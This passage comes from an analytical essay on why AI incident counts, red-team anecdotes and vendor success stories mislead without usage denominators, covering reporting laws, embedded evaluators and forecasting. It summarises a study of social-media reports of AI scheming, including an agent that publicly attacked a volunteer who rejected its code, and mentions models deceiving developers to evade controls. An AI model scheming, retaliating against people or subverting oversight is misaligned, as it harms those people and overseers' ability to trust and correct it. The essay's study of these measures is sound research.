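Exposure had tripled while harm had grown by a factor of about 1.7, so the share of these conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classified the case as mitigating, with medium confidence, and gave that classification a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. The 58.6% includes an adjustment for disagreement about direction, so it is not the probability that chatbots improved. Before that adjustment, about 82% of the random draws would count as mitigating.

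The classification is less reliable than these weights suggest. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure rate, so the number of users cancels out when harm is divided by exposure. The improvement therefore comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations. If other companies' chatbots didn't improve, or if the tests don't reflect ordinary conversations, better data on the number of users would not correct the error. Mengesha and colleagues also acknowledge that the average could hide a worse trend among teenagers, who are involved in most of the prominent suicide cases.

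The evidence is firmer for driverless cars, because companies must report crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage more than tripled, so the estimated number of crashes per mile fell. The case was rated "mitigating", with a weight of 91%. AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and deepfake investment scams received no rating, because attackers don't register their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported. The AI Incident Database's 21 matching scam entries for 2025 represented anywhere from 23 to 970,166 victims, so the number of entries is probably a poor measure of harm.

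### A forecast without exposure

A forecast from January 2026 projected that the AIID would record six to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. The forecasters fitted an exponential curve to the yearly totals, let the growth rate change around 2021, and gave recent years extra weight. That implies growth of about 43% to 62% a year for five years.

The forecast could help the AIID decide how many editors it needs. It is much less useful for judging how dangerous AI will be, because the model doesn't account for how much AI is used or how likely an incident is to be recorded. If use grew twentyfold by 2030 and the chance of recording stayed the same, even an elevenfold rise in recorded incidents would mean that incidents per use had fallen by 45%. The forecasters acknowledged that they were predicting records, not all harms, and that one person had compiled half of the reports. But they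 still recommended that governments concentrate on the categories with the fastest projected growth. Those categories may be the right priorities, but the forecast can't show whether the danger is growing or incidents are just being recorded more often.

### Scheming reports on social media

The study that the OECD logged in March, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), draws its nearly 700 cases from X rather than from news reports. The three researchers, who work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched for posts in which people shared evidence of AI systems scheming or doing something related, such as ignoring instructions.

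| Stage | Posts or incidents |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms and had an image or chat link | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a language model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that another model scored at least 5 out of 9 for strength of evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

Monthly incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the month beginning October 12, 2025, to 319 in the period ending March 12, 2026. Flagged posts rose by a factor of only 1.7.

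The total of 698 depends heavily on the cutoff. A minimum score of 6 would have left 182 incidents, because the other 516 scored exactly 5. False positives could also have inflated the total, since the model had to pick a few hundred real cases out of 183,420 posts. If it wrongly passed one irrelevant post in 400, false positives would make up about half of the 895 posts that passed. The researchers checked the model against human judgments on only 52 posts, too few to rule out such a small error rate. But a constant error rate cannot explain the 4.9-fold rise, because it would have produced only about 1.7 times as many false positives at the end of the period as at the start.

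Greater use of AI agents could explain the rise in reported incidents. Comparing incidents with flagged posts partly adjusts for how much people were discussing scheming, but not for how much work they were giving to agents. Several popular agent products came out during the five months. If people ran six times as many agent sessions at the end as at the start, reported incidents per session fell by 18%.

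Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that their method cannot provide the denominator needed to estimate a propensity to scheme. They list wider deployment and changes in reporting as possible causes of the rise. They also note that X overrepresents technology professionals, that many users never report what they see, and that an apparent scheme may be an ordinary malfunction.

Monthly updates can easily leave out these caveats. In August, The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported that the project had logged more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. But the project had already logged 319 in the 32 days to March 12. Unless the method had changed, much of the apparent surge could have been a return to an earlier level after a low count in June.

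### Dividing incidents by usage

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper about insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing denominator. They built an incident index from AIID cases, lawsuits, and enforcement figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic. Their usage index combined chatbot users, messages, processed tokens and business spending. With 2023 set to 1, the incident index reached 3.77 in 2025 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%.

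Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two of the data series each time, and it fell in 44 of them. That is good evidence that no single series caused the fall. But this test can't detect a bias that most of the series share. If the chance of recording an incident had fallen by 80% as AI failures became routine, the ratio would have fallen just as far even if safety had not improved. The researchers suspect that underreporting to the AIID is growing.

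The size of the fall also depends on how well the numerator matches the denominator. AIID incidents divided by business spending on AI fell by 91% in two years, but most of those incidents involved consumers, who don't contribute to that spending. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. But moderation actions include cases where the company prevented harm, and they increase when it gets better at detecting violations.

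Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in showing that AI is insurable. The paper is nevertheless cautious about the index, calling its conclusion "directional but not definitive" and noting that the index has only three annual data points. It also warns that the worst incidents appear to be getting more severe. An index that gives a wrongful death and a trivial error the same weight would not show such a change.

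### What a biased count can still do

An incomplete count can set a lower limit. If investigators have confirmed four separate cases of a harm, at least four have occurred. The count must exclude duplicates, false reports and general stories, and even then the limit may be far too low to be useful. In the self-harm example, a handful of confirmed cases did nothing to narrow an estimate of 4 million conversations.

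Incident counts are a by-product of incident descriptions, which can reveal new kinds of harm. The strongest case that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found involved an agent whose code a volunteer had declined to add to matplotlib, a widely used software library. The agent then published a blog post attacking the volunteer. No denominator is needed to show that an agent can do this. The AIID had recorded only a small fraction of the incidents in their study, so searching a different source can uncover harms that news coverage misses. Richards and colleagues used the AIID to study how companies and governments respond to failures. They found that having an identifiable company to blame did not reliably lead to accountability.

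The most ambitious defense of incident counts is that a biased count can still show a trend. If a database records 1% of harms in both years and its entries double, then harms have doubled. The bias can be large as long as it stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare two periods instead of estimating absolute levels. To learn whether each use has become more dangerous, an analyst still needs to know how much the systems were used in each period.

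The bias in counts of AI incidents often changes. Journalists may look for similar cases after a famous one, a database can gain or lose a prolific contributor, and new legal reporting duties can reveal old problems. In its report for 2025, the FBI included a section on AI in cybercrime for the first time, listing about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI. The lack of a comparable figure for 2024 doesn't mean there were no such complaints.

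A trend in recorded incidents can mislead even if the chance of recording each kind of harm stays the same. Suppose a database records 10% of conspicuous harms and 0.1% of hidden ones. In the first year there are 1,000 conspicuous harms and 10,000 hidden ones, so the database records 110. In the second year, conspicuous harms double to 2,000 and hidden ones halve to 5,000. The database now records 205, an increase of 86%, although the total number of harms has fallen by 36%. Counting each kind separately would show that conspicuous harms had doubled and hidden ones had halved.

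## Which records would supply the missing rates?

Most of the missing denominators are already in someone's logs. The hypothetical security firm knows it made 200 runs, and an AI company can count its customers' conversations from last month. The table shows the smallest record readers would need to turn each kind of evidence into a rate.

| Evidence | Smallest useful record | What readers could work out |
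|---|---|---|
| Case study of a flaw or attack | Runs, total cost, human help, every target tried, and the rule for stopping | Success rate and cost per success |
| Red-team episode | Scenarios, variants of each, repeats of each variant, and the outcome of every run | How often the behavior occurs, and where |
| Misuse report | Accounts examined, how the company found them, and how each case ended | Share of detected misuse that succeeded |
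| Incident count | Amount of use, divided into the same types as the incidents | Harm per use |

The stopping rule matters because a search that ends when it succeeds overstates the model's success rate. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of runs, and many firms each run it until it finds one flaw. If each firm divides its one success by its number of runs, some will succeed early and report 20% or 50%, and the average of all their reports will be about 4.7%. A reader who knows the rule can correct for it. If a firm stopped at its third success, after 30 runs, leaving out the last run, which had to be a success, gives 2 in 29, or 6.9%, instead of 10%.

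Human help is hard to quantify, but a firm can list what people gave the model, such as the name of the faulty file or a crash to start from. Firms that search for flaws should also say how many of the model's reports were false.

A red-team report needs the outcomes for each variant as well as the total, because a low average can hide a variant in which the model misbehaves every time. It should also include scenarios that the testers abandoned because nothing happened.

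Companies that report misuse often can't learn how a case ended, so they should count the unknown outcomes separately. If a company finds 100 attempted intrusions, confirms that 12 succeeded and 38 failed, and cannot trace the other 50, the success rate among the attempts it found is between 12% and 62%. Most misuse reports don't give readers enough information to calculate even a range this wide. Companies should also date each change in their detection methods, so that readers can tell whether a trend among banned accounts began with such a change.

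To calculate an incident rate, analysts need to know the amount of use in which that harm could occur, so the total number of chatbot messages is rarely enough. If companies published these figures, analysts would no longer have to estimate exposure from surveys and web traffic, as Mengesha and colleagues did.

### What the regulator's files showed about antidepressants

Medicine had a similar problem and has partly solved it. If a drug company intends to use a trial to win approval from the FDA, the US drug regulator, it must register the trial with the agency and state the main outcome in advance. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the articles in medical journals.

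| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published accurately | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's files, only 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. The articles also made the drugs' effect look 32% larger, on average, than it was in the FDA's data. All 12 drugs still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined the FDA's results, so selective publication had exaggerated a real effect.

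A count of trials would have revealed the 22 unpublished ones, but not the 11 that journals presented as positive. To identify those, Turner and colleagues needed to know which outcome each company had chosen beforehand. An AI laboratory that registered only its number of runs could similarly redefine success after seeing the results.

Public registration may also have changed what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials, only two did. Other things changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

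Registering a clinical trial doesn't ensure that its sponsor reports the results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that sponsors had reported results on time for only 41% of trials covered by a US reporting law, and had reported them at all for 64%. But because the trials were on a public register, outsiders could count the missing results and name the sponsors responsible.

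A laboratory could do the same by registering its scenarios, number of runs and main outcome with a body such as NIST before a test. This would suit formal trials and comparisons between models, but not exploratory red-teaming, where testers change their approach as they learn.

### Pilots' reports and patients' side effects

Aviation has separate systems for learning from mistakes and for measuring how often they happen. American pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalize a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. These reports are good for discovering hazards, but they come from people who choose to write, so NASA warns against using them to judge how common a problem is. Accident rates use the numbers of flights and hours flown that airlines must report to the government.

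Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine safety-critical industries. They found that systems rarely both help people learn and hold them accountable, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. An AI regulator might therefore need a confidential channel for near misses and a separate, compulsory one for serious harm. It would also need companies to report usage, to provide a denominator for the reports from either channel.

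Several reporting channels together can capture most events. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that its systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. If that share is right, an analyst with 910 reports can infer that there were about 1,000 collisions. Nobody can correct AI incident counts this way, because nobody knows what share of incidents reaches a database.

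Drug-safety reporting is closer to the present state of AI. Doctors, patients and companies send the FDA reports of suspected side effects, but the FDA's database does not record how many people took each drug. Analysts therefore check whether a side effect appears in a larger share of one drug's reports than of the reports for all other drugs.

The same calculation would work for chatbots. Suppose 40 of 200 complaints about one chatbot mention self-harm (20%), compared with 100 of 2,000 complaints about all other chatbots (5%). The ratio is 4, which is a good reason to investigate. But if the company then fixes a billing problem and 100 billing complaints disappear, the share rises to 40% and the ratio to 8, although the chatbot's behavior toward people at risk hasn't changed.

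The FDA built another system, Sentinel, to get real rates from insurance claims and medical records. The insurers and hospitals keep their patients' data, run the FDA's queries themselves, and return only summary counts. AI companies could answer a regulator's questions about usage in much the same way.

### What the rules require

The main AI laws require companies to report serious incidents, but not to state how much people used the system.

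| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Test the most capable general-purpose models, document attempts to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Originally due in August 2026; in 2025 the European Commission proposed delays to as late as August 2028 | Monitor high-risk systems in use and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
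| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | Follow detailed procedures for meeting duties such as those in Article 55 |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days and publish summaries of risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring data on how much people use an AI system. Companies must collect data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, which could include usage. But the article doesn't specify a usage count, and the public would not necessarily see one.

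The Code of Practice does the most to document failed attempts. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the office asks. Random selection helps prevent companies from showing only the most striking results, but five samples are too few to measure a rate. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will show it. Signatories' incident reports must also describe related patterns, such as near misses. These documents go to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

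Most reporting duties begin only after somebody has been harmed. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, reviewed the rules as of April 2026 and found that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm in almost every case. In California, even the theft of a model doesn't count as a critical safety incident unless it leads to harm such as death or injury. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but the law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Most red-team episodes therefore don't have to be reported. From 2027, California's emergency services office is due to publish an annual summary of the incidents it receives, which will provide another numerator without the missing denominator.

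The rules also judge incidents one at a time. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Grok, an AI model whose users generated about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images an hour at the peak of a scandal. Each image might rank as a moderate harm, even though millions together are severe. EU rules address a similar problem in banking by requiring banks to combine computer failures that share a cause.

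Gomez and colleagues propose tracking ongoing harms with a method that banks use to detect fraud. A company would measure its normal rate of harm and alert the regulator when the rate rose unusually far above it. Suppose the normal rate is 100 harmful conversations per million. With ten million conversations a month, the company should expect 1,000 harmful ones, give or take about 32 (the square root of 1,000) by chance. A month with 1,200 would be a clear warning. But if use had doubled, 1,200 would be far below the expected 2,000. The method can't work without a denominator, so a law based on it would require companies to record one. The method also needs common definitions, because each company could otherwise set its own baseline.

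Another proposal would cover events before they cause harm. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests that developers write a structured argument that a model is safe to release, then report within 24 hours any event that weakens a claim in it. Whether developers would need to count runs depends on how the claims are worded. One success disproves a claim that a model cannot break into a certain type of network. But if the developer claims that the model tries to do so in fewer than one run in 10,000, nobody can tell whether an event weakens the claim without counting the runs.

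The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines to publish one kind of exposure data, their average number of monthly users in the EU, at least twice a year. These counts are too broad to match most incidents, but the requirement shows that regulators can require usage figures from large technology companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have recently gained access to some of the unpublished evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what the six METR employees publish, but it can remove information in predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

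The previous terms gave Anthropic more control. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one of its reports in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the company could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review. The reviewers stated that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Such a statement helps readers, but they have no way to learn of reviews that a company blocked.

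Even a deep assessment can leave out much of the evidence. METR's first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the conclusion.

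A British parliamentary committee asked for more information, but White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK office, refused in a letter of December 4 to provide the full report because it could help other AI developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

Access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report let METR catch a misleading impression. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic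 risk from the models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. The public sentence was probably true, but readers could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

Evaluators can also keep a record of their own changes. METR (2026) published both the original and updated versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report, and told readers to rely on the original. Anyone can compare the two, much as Turner and colleagues compared articles with the FDA's files.

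OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models subvert their developers' controls. OpenAI agreed to let them publicly explain the limits of their work.

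Apollo used that right within three weeks. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project, possibly too much for Apollo to reach a definite finding. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training." OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but if Apollo finds nothing, they will know to ask how much it could examine.

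OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it.

Evaluators could supply some missing denominators fairly easily. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's staff might be able to say how many scenarios OpenAI ran and how many it wrote about. But the pilots mainly concern how models behave, so they are less likely to produce the number of accounts examined for criminal misuse. Getting that number would require another agreement, perhaps with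 a different kind of auditor.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If the evidence stays private, the public has to trust the evaluators' judgment, and other researchers can't improve the methods. This is a strong objection to relying on private audits for broad verdicts about safety, but it is weaker for the numbers in the specification, because an auditor doesn't need a mature science to confirm that a company made 1,000 runs and reported on six.

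### Objections to publishing the numbers

Some of companies' reasons for keeping these records private are good. Anthropic says that certain information would be commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. When the concern is commercial, a company can often publish a rate without its components. For example, "12 harmful conversations per million" doesn't reveal how many customers the company has. The company should include a confidence interval, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the rate comes from 12 cases or 12,000.

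An independent auditor can check records that are too sensitive to publish, but sharing them with another organization gives attackers a new target. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels to limit who sees what. Even so, METR reports that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Auditors should therefore collect summaries where they can and leave the raw records with the company.

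Summaries also help protect users' privacy. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found severe potential for disempowerment (loss of a user's own judgment or control) in fewer than one in 1,000. Anthropic could publish that rate without publishing anyone's conversation. A very small category could still identify someone, so a company should merge such categories before release.

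The risk of helping attackers depends on how detailed the published figures are. If a company reveals that one technique got past its safeguards in 40% of attempts, criminals will try that technique. They learn much less from a yearly success rate across all detected campaigns, and delaying publication by six months or a year gives the company time to fix the weakness. During the delay, the company can commit to the figures by publishing a hash of them, as Anthropic does for software flaws.

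Cost is a weaker objection, because companies can use random samples. Suppose a company has ten million conversations and its monitor flags 20,000 as possible misuse. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 400 cases of real misuse, they can estimate that about 8,000 of the 20,000 are real misuse. If they also read a random 1,000 unflagged conversations and find no misuse, the rule of three implies that the monitor could have missed up to 0.3% of the unflagged conversations, or almost 30,000. The total is then probably between about 8,000 and 38,000. If they read 10,000 unflagged conversations and still found no misuse, the upper limit for the total would fall to about 11,000. At five minutes each, the first 2,000 conversations would take one person about a month. A large AI company could easily spare that time, but it could be a burden for a volunteer project.

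Gaming is harder to prevent, because a company that wants a low rate can divide its incidents by model outputs instead of conversations, or include millions of harmless uses in the denominator. A regulator could fix the unit before counting begins and require separate rates for each type of use. It could also require a second rate, such as incidents per user alongside incidents per conversation, since a change that lowers one may not lower the other. When a company changes its definition, it should publish the old and new series side by side for at least a year.

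## How should a forecaster discount a curated success story?

Until companies publish such records, forecasters have to work with the stories they get, and experiments suggest that many people give selected evidence too much weight. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested this with a guessing game at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the closer their estimate was to the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the other numbers that agreed with this guess. It showed numbers that disagreed only if needed to reach a total of three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before playing.

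In one round, a participant who had started with 150 then saw 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each had an expected value of 70, and the best estimate for the average of all six was 110. A control group that saw the same four numbers, plus a 70 in place of each missing one, had a median guess of 110. People who had to work out the missing numbers had a median guess of 120, halfway between the best estimate and the 130 they would have given if they had forgotten the missing numbers.

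Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0 (full correction for the missing numbers) to 1 (no correction). Over eight rounds, the 74 people who saw selected numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the 38 in the control group, and could expect to earn about 39% less. Of the people whose answers followed a stable pattern, 87% either corrected fully or didn't correct at all.

Almost 80% of participants could say what the numbers above or below 100 would average when Enke asked them directly, so the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. Many also ignored the missing numbers when the computer had chosen at random which ones to hide. They seem to have forgotten that anything was missing. Telling them the right answers after each of several practice rounds didn't help, but a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers they couldn't see cut average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3. Forecasters can give themselves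 the same hint by writing "what am I not seeing?" at the top of the page. METR gave its readers a similar hint when it disclosed how much of its evidence Anthropic had removed.

Forecasters have a harder task than Enke's participants, who knew the selection rule and how many numbers were missing. They must also decide how to interpret a company's silence. In theory, buyers should assume that a seller who says nothing has bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this theory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, as the theory predicts, but many receivers weren't skeptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Forecasters can't count on feedback, because a company's hidden success rate may never become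 public.

Selection can mislead people even when nobody is hiding anything. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' results. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, probably because skilled investors avoid bad projects, leaving only flattering results to learn from. A security firm that gets better at choosing promising targets could likewise give its readers too high an opinion of its model.

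### A procedure

A forecaster who reads a success story can take these steps in order.

1. State the claim you are forecasting. If it is only that a model can do something at all, one verified success settles it. The other steps are for claims about how often something works or happens.
2. Ask what the source would have published if the attempt had failed. Active Site published a trial in which AI made no significant difference, so a success from the same team would deserve nearly full weight. A vendor's blog would probably have stayed silent. A competitor may do the reverse and publish only a model's failures, which deserve the same discount.
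3. Put a range on the number of attempts. Cost is a useful clue. Anthropic's thousand runs at OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so a large developer can easily afford that many.
4. Compute the update from the likelihood ratio, averaging over the possible numbers of attempts before dividing.
5. Check whether the story is independent of those you have already counted.
6. Look for the traces that a high success rate should leave, such as patches, victims or repetitions by other teams.
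7. Set a date for revising the forecast, and write down now what would change your mind.

### From 30% to 40%

Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that a new model finds a serious flaw in 10% of its runs, and a 70% chance that it does so in only 1%. The developer then announces that the model has found one. If the forecaster knows that the model ran only once, the likelihood ratio is 10, which raises the odds from 0.43 to 4.3, or a probability of 81%.

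If the developer doesn't give the number of runs, the forecaster might consider 10, 100 and 1,000 equally likely. The chance of at least one success, averaged over the three run counts, is 88% at the higher rate and 58% at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5, and the probability of the higher rate rises only to 40%. The expected success rate, averaged over both hypotheses, rises from 3.7% to 4.6%. It would have risen to 8.3% if the forecaster had known there was only one run.

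The result depends on the range of run counts the forecaster assumes. A forecaster who thought 1,000 runs impossible, and 10 and 100 equally likely, would arrive at 49% instead of 40%. It's worth trying two or three ranges. If the answers differ a lot, finding out the number of runs is probably more useful than reading another story.

More information can move the forecast a long way in either direction. Each row of this table adds one fact to the announcement.

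| What the forecaster learns next | Probability of the 10% rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 40% |
| The model made 10 runs and 9 failed | 65% |
| The model made 25 runs and 24 failed | 30% |
| The model made 100 runs and 99 failed | 0.03% |
| Another team made one run, having promised to publish the result, and it succeeded | 87% |
| That team's one run failed | 37% |
| That team made ten runs and all of them failed | 20% |

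Each failure the developer reports multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, so 24 failures are enough to cancel the success. This is true whether the developer planned 25 runs or stopped at the first success. Stopping early biases a simple success rate, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio once the reader knows the full count.

The 0.03% is far too confident for a real model because the example allows only two success rates. A forecaster who also considered a 3% success rate would find that one success in 100 runs fits it reasonably well. The other team's run should also count fully only if it uses a different program, because a second success on the same program would mainly confirm that this program has a flaw the model can find.

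The same problem arises with several announcements. Suppose five developers each report one success. If their numbers of runs are independent, the forecaster can multiply the five likelihood ratios and reach a probability of 78%, slightly less than for one success in one known run. But if all five developers make the same number of runs, and the forecaster doesn't know whether that number is 10, 100 or 1,000, the five announcements raise the probability only to 45%. If the five announcements are news articles about a single success, it stays at 40%.

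Traces can be more informative than further announcements. Suppose the forecaster gives other teams an 80% chance of reporting similar successes within three months if the true rate is 10%, and a 30% chance if it is 1%. If they do, the forecaster's probability that the rate is 10% rises from 40% to 64%; otherwise it falls to 16%.

But some traces take a long time to appear. VulnCheck's count of CVEs credited to Anthropic grew about elevenfold between April and November 2026, so a forecaster who treated the April count as final would have badly underestimated what the models were finding. The revision date should allow time for maintainers to confirm and publish flaws. For crimes, an absence of traces is weaker evidence whatever the date, because successful criminals try not to leave any.

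### Most forecasters expected too little

Distrust of success stories may lead a forecaster to predict too little progress, and recent AI forecasts have mostly erred in that direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October. The general public and superforecasters, who are chosen for their excellent records in forecasting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader would have done well to allow six to 18 months for what they promised in six.

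| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
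| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most but still much too low. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to its earlier pace, so he often chose a number halfway between the two, but the faster pace continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that scores tend to multiply rather than rise by a fixed amount. If a model's success rate at finding flaws has just doubled from 1% to 2%, a forecaster should take 4% seriously as the next step, not just 3%.

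Todd's review has a selection problem too. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and he scored them in October. By then, forecasts that were too low could already have been exceeded, but most that were too high could not yet be proved wrong. Todd suspects that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading developers will prove too high. The timing can't explain a miss as large as 94% against 32%, but it could make the pattern look more one-sided than it was. The misses also probably share a cause, the faster trend after 2024, so they are not independent evidence.

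Forecasters missed mostly on tests, mathematics and revenue. They generally expected little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd found that they were right. His review is therefore a good reason to expect models to become more capable quickly, but a much weaker reason to expect a lot more damage, because damage also depends on how people use the models and how well others defend themselves.

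Discounting a weak success story usually means updating very little on it. In the worked example, an announcement with a likelihood ratio of 1 would have left the forecast at its starting value of 30%. Lowering the forecast to 10% because the announcement looked like hype would have treated it as evidence against the model. That is justified only if a weak model is more likely than a strong one to produce such an announcement, as when a vendor calls its product reliable and has the logs but leaves out the success rate.

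That makes the starting forecast very important, and the best basis for it is usually a trend measured the same way for several years. A projection of raw incident counts doesn't qualify, because the bias in those counts keeps changing.

### A trend that includes the failures

METR's "time horizons" are the best-known trend of this sort. METR gives AI models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Since failures count as much as successes, a single impressive success can't raise the time horizon much.

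*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. The original data, from March 2025, had shown a doubling about every seven months, or a little more than threefold growth in a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the current pace, a disappointing result from a year-old model comes from a system with about a tenth of today's time horizon.

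The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, pointed out that METR had calculated the human time for each task from successful attempts only. Including the failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

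A 2.3-fold error in the level shifts the forecast date at which models reach a given time horizon by only a little over four months, at one doubling every 3.6 months.

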